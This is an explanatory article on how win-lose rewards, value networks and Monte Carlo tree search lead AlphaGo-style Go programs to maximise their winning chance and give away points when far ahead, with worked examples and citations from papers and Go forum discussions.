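# Why win-lose rewards make AlphaGo-style programs maximise the chance of winning and not the margin of victory

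## How is Go scored, and how does an AlphaGo-style program learn to play it?

Go is a board game for two players in which the one with more points at the end wins. In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo became the first to beat a professional player on a full-sized board without a handicap, and most strong Go programs since then follow its design. These programs often give points away when a win looks certain, which puzzles people who watch them. They do this because the signal they learn from records only who won, so they play to maximise their chance of winning, not their margin of victory.

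### Points, komi and the result

The board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines with 361 intersections, or points. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point, starting with Black. Stones never move, but a player removes an opposing group from the board by occupying every empty point next to it. A player may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in succession.

Under area scoring, which the Chinese rules use, each player gets one point for every intersection their stones occupy and one for every empty intersection that only their stones surround. These empty intersections are the player's territory. Japanese and Korean rules count territory and captured stones instead, and usually produce the same winner.

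The first move is worth something like five to seven points by the end of the game, so White receives compensation for going second. This is the komi, usually 6.5 points under Japanese rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules, and the half point rules out a draw. The margin is the difference in points after komi. With a komi of 7.5, seen from Black's side:

margin = Black's area − White's area − 7.5

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) lists the first formal game of AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui, the European champion, as a 2.5-point win for AlphaGo, which played White. If every intersection ended up with one side or the other, Fan Hui had 183 points and AlphaGo had 178. He was five points ahead on the board but lost by 2.5 after the komi of 7.5 points was counted for White (183 − 178 − 7.5 = −2.5). Dividing the same 361 points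 differently would change the margin, but the result could only be a win or a loss.

| Black's area | White's area | Margin for Black | Winner | Result for Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | 176 | +1.5 | Black | +1 |
| 184 | 177 | −0.5 | White | −1 |
| 183 | 178 | −2.5 | White | −1 |
| 164 | 197 | −40.5 | White | −1 |

Changing the score from 185–176 to 184–177 moves one intersection and changes the winner, while going on to 164–197 moves twenty more and leaves the winner the same. A win by 0.5 points and a win by 40.5 points count as the same result, both in training and in a tournament table. Many games are never counted, because a player who sees no hope of winning resigns. AlphaGo and Fan Hui played five formal and five informal games, and nine of the ten ended in resignation, so those nine have a winner but no margin.

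When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and may put several extra stones on the board before play begins. These handicap stones put White far behind from the start. Players normally drop the komi in such games or cut it to half a point. Silver and colleagues kept it at 7.5 when AlphaGo gave four stones to three of the best programs of the time, because they had trained its position evaluator only for that komi. AlphaGo still won 77% of these games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

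### How the program chooses a move

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo, has the simplest design in the family, and later programs copied it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a neural network that takes in the current position, the seven positions before it and the colour to move. One part of the network, the policy network, gives a probability for each possible move, including a pass. Another part, the value network, forecasts the result for the player to move as a single number between −1 and +1. Go players usually see this number as a percentage called the winrate, where −1 becomes 0%, 0 becomes 50% and +1 becomes 100%.

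Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead of simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search repeatedly explores promising continuations and averages the results. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for every move. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position once. The search then goes back up the line, adding one visit to each move's count and updating the move's average value, which is always measured from the point of view of the player making the move.

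A formula known as PUCT decides which line to follow. At each position s on the way down, the search picks the move a with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, so this term favours moves that have turned out well. The rest is a bonus for exploration. P(s,a) is the probability the policy network gives the move, so early simulations favour moves that look plausible before any search. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has visited the move, and it is in the denominator, so the bonus shrinks as the search returns to the same move. N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and its square root slowly raises the bonus of moves the search has neglected. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus relative to Q(s,a).

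Suppose c is 1 and a position has two legal moves with 100 visits between them. The first move has 90 visits, an average value of 0.20 and a policy probability of 0.7, so its total is 0.20 plus a bonus of 0.08, or 0.28. The second has 10 visits, an average of 0.10 and a probability of 0.3, so its total is 0.10 plus a bonus of 0.27, or 0.37. The next simulation therefore goes to the second move, although its average is worse. If that average stays at 0.10, seven more visits shrink the bonus enough for the first move to have the higher total again. In the long run the choice depends mainly on the averages, and most visits go to the move with the highest Q.

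When the simulations run out, the program normally plays the move with the most visits. Silver and colleagues chose this rule for the original AlphaGo instead of playing the move with the highest average, because a few outlying evaluations can distort an average more easily than a visit count. The formula does not include points. Q is an average of forecasts of who will win, and P is a guess at which move the search will favour.

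### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero started with random network weights, so it played randomly at first. It improved through self-play, learning from games against itself. In each position, it ran a search and chose a move based on how many times the search had visited each option. For the first 30 moves of a game, it picked at random in proportion to these visit counts, so that the games varied. After that, it played the most visited move. It also mixed random noise into the policy probabilities at the root of the search, so that any legal move might be tried.

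The game ends when both sides pass, when it reaches 722 moves or when the program resigns. DeepMind let the program resign clearly lost games to save computing time, but played a tenth of the games to the end to check that the program could have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned. A scoring routine applies the Tromp-Taylor rules to the finished board. These rules are a strict form of area scoring that works even where the players have left borders open. The routine returns a reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, whatever the margin.

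The program then stores one record for each position in the game. A record holds the position, the share of visits that each move received, and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Every position in a game therefore gets the same result, with the sign depending on whose turn it is. The records do not show where the winner gained or lost points.

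Training adjusts the network so that its two outputs come closer to these records. If p(a) is the policy's probability for move a, π(a) the search's share of visits for it and v the forecast of the result, the quantity to minimise is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

with the sum running over all moves, plus a small penalty on large weights that guards against overfitting. The squared term trains the value network on results: it is smallest when the forecast matches who won. The sum trains the policy network on visits, and is smallest when the policy proposes moves in the same proportions in which the search explored them. Since the search usually finds better moves than the raw policy, the policy improves by imitating it.

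The improved network goes back into the search, which then produces stronger games for the next round of training. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network took over generating these games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. This test also counted wins and ignored margins. The first training run took three days and 4.9 million games, and a second run with a larger network took 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues show a self-play game from the 70th hour that White wins by half a point. A game like that produces the same win-loss labels for training as a lopsided win, because the program uses the score only to determine the winner.

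### From AlphaGo to KataGo

The original AlphaGo of 2016 was trained in three stages. DeepMind first trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet Go server, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then improved it by playing it against its own earlier versions, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. Finally, they trained a separate value network to predict the winner, using 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game. They had first tried using every position of each human game, but neighbouring positions look almost alike and share one result, so the network memorised the outcomes without learning to judge new positions.

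AlphaGo also evaluated positions by rollouts, in which a very fast but rather crude policy played both sides to the end of the game. The search gave the rollout's outcome and the value network's forecast equal weight. A rollout ends on a full board, so the program could have used the point difference, but it used only which side won. A version of this program beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

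AlphaGo Zero used no human games or rollouts, and it merged the two networks into one with two outputs. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol 100–0. After the 40-day run, its Elo rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the Lee Sedol version. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the stronger player.

In December 2017, the preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* presented DeepMind's AlphaZero, which applies one algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published a fuller account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, a year later. Because chess games can end in a draw, they added a third result, 0, to AlphaGo Zero's win and loss. They also dropped the 55% test and always used the newest network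 to produce the games. The training signal for Go did not change, because the komi rules out draws. AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

DeepMind never released these programs, but others have built similar ones that people can download and study. Leela Zero, which Gian-Carlo Pascutto started in 2017, recreates AlphaGo Zero from its published description, using self-play games generated on volunteers' computers. SAI, a modification of Leela Zero, estimates the winrate for a range of komi values instead of just one. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, keeps AlphaZero's training loop but also predicts the score and gives it a small weight in what it maximises.

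The plain win-lose reward is still the standard target. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) compares a simpler learning method with AlphaZero, which it trains by what it calls the standard self-play procedure: once a game has finished, its outcome becomes the value target for every position in it. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) describes the "standard AlphaZero recipe" in the same way, with search visit counts used to train the policy and final outcomes used to train the value. Both teams trained their own versions of AlphaZero on small games such as Connect Four, so their papers are evidence of what researchers now take as the default, not of what every Go program in use does. In the simpler method, each position learns from the best position one move ahead instead of from the end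 of the game, but the values passed back still start from the outcome of a finished game.

QZero, a Go program from January 2026, departs from the default win-lose reward. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, gave it a fixed reward for winning plus a smaller reward that grows with the logarithm of the margin, so a win by half a point earns about 5.4 and a win by 40.5 points about 8.2. They describe the second reward as optional, and added it because earlier programs did not play for every point in the endgame once the outcome was hard to reverse.

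## How does a win-lose reward become a program that maximises its chance of winning?

The standard reward has only two values, one for a win and one for a loss, which is enough to make a program trained on it maximise its chance of winning. QZero's reward for a win instead grows with the margin.

### From reward to winrate

Let p be the probability that the player to move wins from some position. The final reward z is +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

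E[z] = p · (+1) + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

A winning probability of 50% gives an expected reward of 0, 75% gives 0.50 and 95% gives 0.90. Every extra percentage point adds 0.02, so the move with the highest expected reward is always the move with the highest probability of winning. The formula p = (v + 1)/2 converts a value v back into the winrate that players see on the screen. AlphaGo resigned when the value of its best move fell below −0.8, which Silver and colleagues describe as a 10% chance of winning (2 × 0.10 − 1 = −0.8). Writers often confuse the two scales. For example, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls AlphaGo Zero's v an estimate of the probability of winning, although v predicts the game's result z, which is −1 or +1.

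The sizes of the two rewards don't matter as long as a win earns more than a loss. If the reward is a for a win and b for a loss, and p is the chance of winning, the expected reward is b + (a − b)p, which rises with p whenever a is larger than b. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward is p itself, and raising the reward for a win to 100 would not make a program play for points. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trace the weak endgame moves of AlphaGo's successors to this reward in *Leela Zero Score*, because all won final positions are equivalent under it.

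Chess also allows draws, which are worth 0, so the expected reward is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A certain draw is then worth as much as an even chance of winning or losing. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* distinguishes AlphaGo Zero, which "estimates and optimises the probability of winning", from AlphaZero, which optimises the expected outcome. In Go, a half-point komi rules out draws, so the two goals are identical.

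The goal also excludes anything else that z leaves out, including the length of the game. In Hex, a board game without points, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) notes that AlphaZero's training for this game contains no term that favours quick wins. In one position from that study, the program gave a move that wins at once a lower probability than a move that wins one turn later.

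### Two moves for Black

Suppose Black has to choose between defending a weak group and taking more territory. Move A defends the group and leads to a win by 1.5 points with probability 0.95. Move B takes the territory and leads to a win by 21.5 points with probability 0.75. If either plan fails, Black loses by 10.5 points.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| If Black wins | +1.5 (probability 0.95) | +21.5 (probability 0.75) |
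| If Black loses | −10.5 (probability 0.05) | −10.5 (probability 0.25) |
| Expected reward | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 |
| Expected margin | 0.95 × 1.5 − 0.05 × 10.5 = 0.9 | 0.75 × 21.5 − 0.25 × 10.5 = 13.5 |

Move A's expected reward and expected margin are the same number only by coincidence. A program that maximises expected reward plays A, while one that maximises expected margin plays B. Over 100 such games, A wins 95 and gains 90 points in total, while B wins 75 and gains 1,350.

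Making B's wins larger would not change the first program's choice, because its expected reward does not depend on the winning margin. The second program would accept a lot of risk. If B won with probability q, its expected margin would be 32q − 10.5, which exceeds A's 0.9 once q is above about 0.36. The second program would therefore give up a 95% chance of winning for a 36% chance, as long as the wins were by 21.5 points. *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018) gives this as a reason not to replace the result with the score, because a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a large chance of a half-point win.

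### Learning the winrate from wins and losses

The probabilities in the table came from nowhere, and a real program has to learn them from wins and losses. The squared error in the training formula makes this possible. If a position leads to a win with probability p, a forecast v has an expected squared error of

p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)(1 + v)² = (v − (2p − 1))² + 4p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on v, so the error is smallest when v = 2p − 1. The course text *Conditional Expectation and The BLP* gives the general rule that, under squared error, the best predictor is the conditional expectation, the average outcome given the available information.

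If Black wins two out of three games from a position, a forecast of +1 has an expected squared error of 1.33, a forecast of 0 has an error of 1, and the correct forecast of 1/3 has an error of 0.89. Training moves the forecast v towards 1/3 in small steps, each proportional to z − v, where z is the game's result. When v is 1/3, a win raises it by an amount proportional to 2/3 and a loss lowers it by twice as much. Wins are twice as common, so the changes cancel out on average.

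In *On the accuracy of winrates* (2018), Spight asked other members of a Go forum how far anyone could trust such numbers. Another member, dfan, explained the training with the same example on a scale from 0 to 1, where the forecast settles near 2/3. He added that the same position rarely comes up many times in training, so in practice the network has to average over similar positions.

A value network can fail to learn the average result if it memorises its training games. It then reproduces each game's z, and its forecasts for those games move towards +1 and −1. AlphaGo's first value network, which memorised human games, had an average squared error of 0.19 on its training positions but 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues instead trained a network on self-play games, which fitted its training positions less closely, with an error of 0.226, but forecast new ones much better, with an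 error of 0.234.

If the network learns the example perfectly, it gives the position after move A a value of 0.90 for Black and the position after move B a value of 0.50. B's wins are 20 points larger than A's, but this difference doesn't affect either value.

### Why the search and the policy follow

The search averages these forecasts, and the average still represents a winrate, expressed on a scale from −1 to +1. Suppose three positions reached through a move have winrates of 95%, 90% and 70%. Their values are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40, which average 0.70, the value of an 85% winrate. If the search reaches the end of a game, it uses the result under the rules, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, instead of a forecast.

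Chess programs traditionally used alpha-beta search instead, which gives a position the value of the line in which both sides choose their best moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* argues that averaging suits neural networks better, because their errors tend to cancel out over many positions, whereas alpha-beta carries the largest errors up to the current position. The disadvantage of averaging is that it includes lines a good player would avoid, but these count for less as the search spends more of its visits on better moves.

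The program plays the most visited move, so the visits have to follow the winrates. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that they do. Under the PUCT formula, the shares of visits approximate the distribution y over moves that maximises

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The sum is the average value the program would get by choosing each move a with probability y(a). The second term penalises departures from the policy network's proposals P, where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much two distributions differ. The weight λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the number of simulations N grows, so a long search depends much more on the winrates than on the proposals. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the same solution more intuitively, as the distribution at which all moves have the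 same total of value and exploration bonus.

In the earlier PUCT example, the first move had an average value of 0.20 and a policy probability of 0.7, and the second had an average value of 0.10 and a policy probability of 0.3. If those averages stay fixed, the solution gives the first move 84% of the visits after 100 simulations and 97% after 10,000. The approximation is less reliable in short searches, because a newly discovered good move can need many more simulations to reach a large share of the visits.

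Training then adjusts the policy network to match these visit shares more closely. In the example with moves A and B, the search visits A more often, so the policy network raises A's probability, and the next search favours A more strongly from the start. The value network is trained on games in which both sides choose moves this way, so its forecasts reflect the improved play. Silver and colleagues describe this alternation between evaluating a way of playing and improving it as a form of policy iteration, a classic reinforcement learning method. Both steps use the chance of winning, not the margin of victory.

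### The same goal in the original AlphaGo

The original AlphaGo reached this goal by a more direct route. In its second training stage, the policy network played complete games without any search, and DeepMind changed its weights ρ after each batch of games according to

change in ρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

Here p(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to move a in position s. The derivative is the direction to change the weights to make that move more likely. After a win, z is +1 and the update makes every move the network played in that game more likely, while after a loss it makes them all less likely.

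Averaged over many games, this update points in the direction that increases the expected reward fastest. Suppose the network plays move A with probability q and move B otherwise. It wins with probability 0.95q + 0.75(1 − q) = 0.75 + 0.20q, so its expected reward is 0.50 + 0.40q. This is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the network towards always playing A. If z were the margin, the expected reward would be 13.5 − 12.6q, and training would push the network towards always playing B.

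A single game is a poor guide to which moves are good, because a loss makes the good moves in that game less likely along with the bad ones. DeepMind averaged this out over 10,000 batches of 128 games, or 1.28 million games in all. On a second pass through the training, it also replaced the result z with z − v(s), where v(s) is the value network's forecast of the result. From a position with a forecast of 0.9, a win then counts for 0.1 and a loss for −1.9. Subtracting the forecast reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the updates, since the forecast is the same whichever move the network picks.

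The trained network won more than 80% of its games against the version that only imitated human players. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, compared with 11% for the best earlier network trained on human moves alone. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) trained a similar network in a single round without subtracting a forecast, and that network won 70% of its games against Pachi. Silver and colleagues describe this stage of AlphaGo's training as adjusting the policy towards "the correct goal of winning games" rather than predicting human moves accurately.

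AlphaGo's rollouts also counted only who won. A move that wins 75 of its 100 rollouts has an average result of 0.50, which is again 2 × 0.75 − 1. When AlphaGo combined this with the value network's forecast, it was averaging two winrates, although for players of very different strength.

### When playing to win and playing for points agree

Go has no dice and no hidden information, so under perfect play every position has a fixed result. Silver and colleagues define this result, v*, by working backwards from the end of the game. A finished game has the value +1 or −1 for the player to move, and any earlier position has the value

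v*(s) = max over moves a of −v*(position after a)

The minus sign appears because the opponent moves next. If we replace the result with the margin, we get a second quantity, m*(s), which is the final margin when both sides play perfectly for points. The margin is never zero because komi includes a half point. A larger margin can turn a loss into a win but never the reverse. So at every step as we work backwards from the end of the game, v* is +1 where m* is positive and −1 where m* is negative.

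If any move wins under perfect play, the move with the best margin also wins, but a winning move may not have the best margin. If three moves lead to margins of +21.5, +1.5 and −10.5 under perfect play, a player maximising the margin must choose the first, while a player who only needs to win can choose either of the first two.

Morandin and colleagues call the two standards "score-perfect" and "winning-perfect" play. In their experiments on a 7×7 board, they set komi at 9.5. Score-perfect play by both sides gives Black a lead of exactly nine points before komi, so White wins by half a point. If White loses even one point through a mistake, Black wins unless Black makes a mistake in return. The two standards therefore require the same moves from White at the start. For Black, every first move is winning-perfect because none can avoid defeat against perfect play, but only some keep the loss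 to half a point.

With perfect play, move A would also be no safer than move B. If both moves won, each would have a winning probability of 1, so giving up 20 points could not make the win more certain. A perfect player who cared only about the result might still play A, but only because the two moves would be equally good.

Giving up points for safety only makes sense when later play is uncertain. In Go, the uncertainty comes from the players, since Black may misplay the complications after B or be unable to read them out far enough to know who is ahead. When the chance of winning is strictly between 0 and 1, the two goals can favour different moves, because averaging results is different from averaging margins. Black loses one game in four after B, even though B's average margin of 13.5 points would be a comfortable win in a single game.

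### Whose chance of winning?

The 95% for move A depends on the players as well as the board. Silver and colleagues define a value as the expected result when the same policy chooses the moves for both sides, so p is the share of games that Black would win if both sides played like the program.

The forecast is for games in which one program plays both sides, and which program that is depends on the training. For the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, it was the policy network playing without search. For the version that beat Lee Sedol, it was the whole of AlphaGo playing fast games against itself. For AlphaGo Zero, it was the full program at its training speed of about 0.4 seconds per move. In a match with two hours per side, the program searches much longer on each move, so even its own side plays better than the program in the forecast.

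The program maximises its chance of winning against a copy of itself, so its chosen move may not be the best one against its actual opponent. In four-stone handicap games against weaker programs, AlphaGo's value network predicted the result as if White had given those stones to an equally strong player. White would usually lose such a game, but AlphaGo, playing White, won most of its games. A weaker opponent might also fail to punish move B, so that B would win almost every time.

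The estimated chance of winning also holds only for the komi used in training. Wu and colleagues trained a network that estimates winrates for 41 different values of komi. In one position, it estimated Black's chance of winning at 60% with a komi of 2.5 points, 42% with 6.5 and 34% with 7.5. They say the program DeepZenGo was at a disadvantage in a game it lost to the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, because its network was trained for a komi of 7.5 and the game used 6.5.

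Even for the right players and komi, the winrate is an estimate. Under perfect play the position is already won or lost, so a winrate of 60% measures the network's uncertainty. If the network is well calibrated, about 60 of every 100 positions with this winrate end in a win in games between such players. Spight doubted that programs were this well calibrated, and pointed out that they are trained to win games rather than to evaluate positions accurately.

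He also compared two analyses of the same game by the program Leela Elf, one with a search setting of 100,000 rollouts and the other with 200,000. The two winrates differed by at least three percentage points in 11 of 137 positions. The shorter search also tended to err in the same direction for several moves in a row. The sign of the difference changed 50 times after he adjusted for its typical value, compared with about 68 changes expected by chance. This suggests that lasting features of a position caused the errors, but the test covers only one game, and a longer search by the same program is not an independent check.

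To choose the best move, the program only needs its winrates to be in the right order. Another forum member, moha, argued that the order must be fairly reliable, since the program's strength depends on it. Errors also matter less when two moves lead to similar positions, because both estimates are wrong by about the same amount. An error of three percentage points would not reverse the choice between move A at 95% and move B at 75%, but it could easily reverse a choice between moves at 99.2% and 99.4%, even if one gave up 20 points of score.

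## Why does the program give up points once it is ahead?

A program that is ahead may give up points to make its win safer, which raises its chance of winning. It may also be choosing between moves that all win, in which case the reward is the same however many points it keeps. Discussions of AlphaGo often fail to separate these two causes, but only the second explains the moves that look pointless.

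### Paying points for safety

Move A in the earlier example is a safety trade because Black wins by 20 points less but wins 95% of the time instead of 75%. Strong human players make such trades too. In the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, yamiyodare suggested a way to make AlphaGo win by more, and ez4u replied that professionals who think they are ahead may also reduce uncertainty instead of maximising their lead. Kirby pointed to the game AlphaGo lost to Lee Sedol, in which it had estimated the chance of Lee playing his decisive move at about 1 in 10,000. A player who is ahead can give up a few points for a simpler position, where such surprises are less likely.

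Later in *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, in a debate with Novack, Spight described a more formal way to play cautiously, which the mathematician Berlekamp called sentestrat. The player answers every opposing move that raises the "temperature", roughly the value of the most urgent move on the board. Barring mistakes and certain repeated captures, this limits what the opponent can gain, so Spight thought it worth considering for a player who is far enough ahead.

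Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, notes that strong players of many strategy games prefer simple options when winning and complications when losing. He gives this as one reason for adding layers to KataGo's network that summarise the whole board, so its choice of local moves can depend on who is ahead.

A safety trade gives up points in return for a safer win, but Spight complained that many of the programs' endgame moves look silly rather than safe. In another thread, *Bad endgames by bots*, moha objected that giving up points for nothing doesn't improve the winrate either. moha is right, but a program that maximises its winrate avoids a move only if the move lowers the winrate. A slack move keeps the win but gives up points that another move would have kept, and it may leave the winrate unchanged.

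### Why the winrates bunch together

In a close game, a point makes a visible difference to the winrate, but the difference shrinks as the lead grows. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays with handicap*, describe the winrate as an S-shaped function of points, a sigmoid. If each extra point multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.22, the curve gives these values:

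| Expected lead | Winrate | Gain from one more point (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 88.1% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 98.2% | 0.32 |
| 30 | 99.75% | 0.04 |

The curve gets steeper as the game nears its end, because there are fewer chances left for the lead to change. If each point multiplies the odds by about 55, a lead of 1.5 points already gives a winrate of 99.75%, the same as a lead of 30 points in the table. So even a small lead can put the winrate so close to 0 or 1 that moves barely change it.

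Morandin and colleagues compare this to the vanishing gradient problem in neural networks. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to how much it affects the error. When a sigmoid's output is close to 0 or 1, its curve is almost flat, so the weights before it have little effect on the error and barely change. The winrate curve flattens in the same way. Its slope at winrate p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.01 at 99%. The search chooses moves and doesn't adjust weights, but it has a similar problem when the program is far ahead, because a large difference in points barely changes the number it uses to compare moves.

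### How the ranking becomes noise

Late in a game, Black might have three winning moves, C, D and E, with winrates of 99.4%, 99.3% and 99.2%. The program only has estimates of these, and three versions of its network might give the following:

| Move | Margin | True winrate | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | +21.5 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| D | +11.5 | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
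| E | +1.5 | 99.2% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

None of the estimates is wrong by more than 0.6 percentage points, yet each network ranks a different move first. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, C comes first about 42% of the time, D 33% and E 25%. A real program may rank C first more often, because the errors for similar moves tend to be similar. But if the true winrates were equal, even a perfect value network would rate all three moves the same.

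Choosing at random between winning moves usually loses points, because most of them give a smaller margin than the best one. In this example, choosing each move with equal probability would lose 10 points on average. The program gets the same reward for a narrow win as for a wide one, so it could equally choose C and win by 21.5 points. As the lead shrinks, though, losing more points eventually threatens the win. The moves' winrates then differ again, which leads the program to choose moves that keep its remaining points.

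### What the search does when values are flat

The program's choice also depends on the policy network, which influences where the search spends its visits. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* gives an explicit formula for the shares of visits that the search approaches:

y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

P is the policy probability, Q is the average value, and λ is a weight that shrinks in longer searches. The number α makes the shares add up to 1. If all moves have the same Q, they all have the same denominator, so each move's share of the visits equals its policy probability. Wu also notes in a footnote that when values are constant, the search distributes its visits roughly in proportion to the policy.

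Suppose the policy network gives C a probability of 0.2, D 0.3 and E 0.5, and the search knows the true winrates exactly, so the moves' values are 0.988, 0.986 and 0.984. With an exploration constant of 1, a search of 1,600 simulations gives C about 22% of the visits, D 31% and E 47%. The program plays E and wins by 1.5 points, even though its estimates contain no errors and C has a slightly higher winrate. The search would need about 46,000 simulations for C to catch up with E in visits.

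The search overrides the policy much more easily when the moves differ in value. If move A has a value of 0.90 and move B has a value of 0.50, A would still get about 96% of the visits even if the policy gave B a probability of 0.7.

Training adjusts the policy towards the visit shares, but in a decided position these are mostly close to the probabilities the policy already gives. A preference for E can therefore survive across rounds of training without any evidence that E is better. If C had a slightly but consistently better chance of winning, its share could still grow over many rounds, from 20% to 22% and so on. A larger margin alone wouldn't have this effect, because it doesn't increase the reward.

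Programmers have a reason to keep visits proportional to the policy. In Wu's informal tests, this seemed to matter for the policy to converge. Other formulas could disrupt training even when they made the program stronger in matches, unless he corrected the visit counts before using them as training targets. Spreading the visits differently also wouldn't be enough to make the program favour the move with more points.

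### Laziness without a neural network

Programmers knew about this problem before AlphaGo. *On the Laziness of Monte-Carlo Game Tree Search in Non-tight Situations* (Althofer, 2008) studied it in a game so simple that the best move is obvious. Two players race stones along separate lanes, where they cannot interfere with each other. Each player moves one or two squares per turn, and the first to reach the end wins. In the races below, Black's best first move is always two squares. The program plays random games after each possible move and chooses the move that wins most often.

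With 64 random games per move, Black never made the slower first move in 10,000 tight races, in which Black had six squares to go and White had five. When White had ten squares to go, Black made the slower first move in 4,453 of 10,000 races and still won all 10,000.

These numbers follow from the rules of the game. In the tight race, random play wins about 57% of the time after a double step and 28% after a single step, so 64 games are usually enough to tell the moves apart. In the lopsided race, a double step always wins and a single step wins 511 times out of 512. The single step therefore wins all 64 of its random games about 88% of the time, which leaves the two moves tied. Choosing between tied moves at random would produce the slower move in about 44% of races, almost exactly what Althofer observed. The program has no policy network to break ties, so the result shows its indifference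 to the margin without any habits learned in training.

### What resignation removes from training

Self-play programs also see fewer decided positions than they would if they finished every game. Because AlphaGo Zero resigned some games, its training data lacked the endgames that would have followed. The practice continues in the chess program described in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which plays only 20% of its games without resignation. It uses those games to set a resignation threshold intended to keep mistaken resignations of won or drawn games below 2.5%.

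Pasqualini and colleagues explain that Leela Zero also skips useless play at the end of its training games, since a player who can win by passing has no need to continue. They had to drop this shortcut when they trained a version on points, because a winning player could still increase the margin.

KataGo plays its training games to the end but gives less weight to decided positions. Once the losing side's winrate has stayed below 5% for five turns, the program searches less and records fewer positions. The probability of recording a position falls from 100% at a winrate of 5% to 46% at 2% and 10% at zero. Wu prefers this to resignation because it gives less biased training data and a final score for every game. He adds that KataGo can still learn from decided positions because it also tries to improve the score.

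If the program finished every training game instead of resigning, the network would get more practice in decided positions and might estimate winrates there more accurately. It still would not learn to keep points, because a plain win-lose reward is the same for any win, however many points the program gives up in the endgame. Resignation may therefore worsen the problem, but it does not cause it.

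### Playing from behind

The same reward explains why a losing program may play recklessly. Suppose Black can choose a quiet move that wins 1% of the time and otherwise loses by 4.5 points, or an invasion that wins 4% of the time and otherwise loses by 40.5. The expected rewards are −0.98 and −0.92, so the program invades. Every loss gets the same reward, so the extra 36 points don't affect its choice. A player who only cares about winning should make the same choice, just as a player who is ahead should give up points to make the win safer.

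If no move has a realistic chance, the winrates bunch near 0 and the ranking becomes noise again. Averaging can then make a hopeless threat look slightly better than a quiet move. Suppose the opponent can easily answer a threat, and the search spends 98 of 100 visits on the correct answer, worth −0.99 to Black, and two on replies that let Black win, worth +0.90. The average is about −0.95, so the threat looks better than a quiet move worth −0.99, although the opponent will almost certainly answer it. Such threats may lose points by filling in Black's own territory or using up moves that would have been useful later, but the reward does not count those points.

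A milder version of this occurs in Althofer's races. When Black had six squares to go and White only three, Black won 1 in 16 random games after a double step and could never win after a single step. With 16 random games per move, the double step often failed to win even once, and Black chose the hopeless single step 1,775 times out of 10,000. With 64 games per move, Black chose it only 80 times. More search helps as long as one of the moves has some chance of winning.

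A handicap game puts White in this position from the first move. Morandin and colleagues say that programs trained only on wins and losses play such games badly because the winrate stops being a useful guide. But AlphaGo won its four-stone games, so a much stronger player can sometimes catch up even when winrates barely differ between moves. It did so even though it could not tell from its forecasts which difficult positions a weaker opponent was likely to misplay.

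### Are extra points insurance against mistakes?

A larger lead should protect a program that might make a mistake later. Spight raised this objection early in the AlphaGo thread, arguing that after several small moves in a winning position, a later error may be larger than the remaining margin. A member called mitsun replied that the program's calculation of risk already includes this. If a lead of 1.5 points loses more often than a lead of 21.5, its winrate should be lower. Spight answered that the winrate is an estimate with its own errors.

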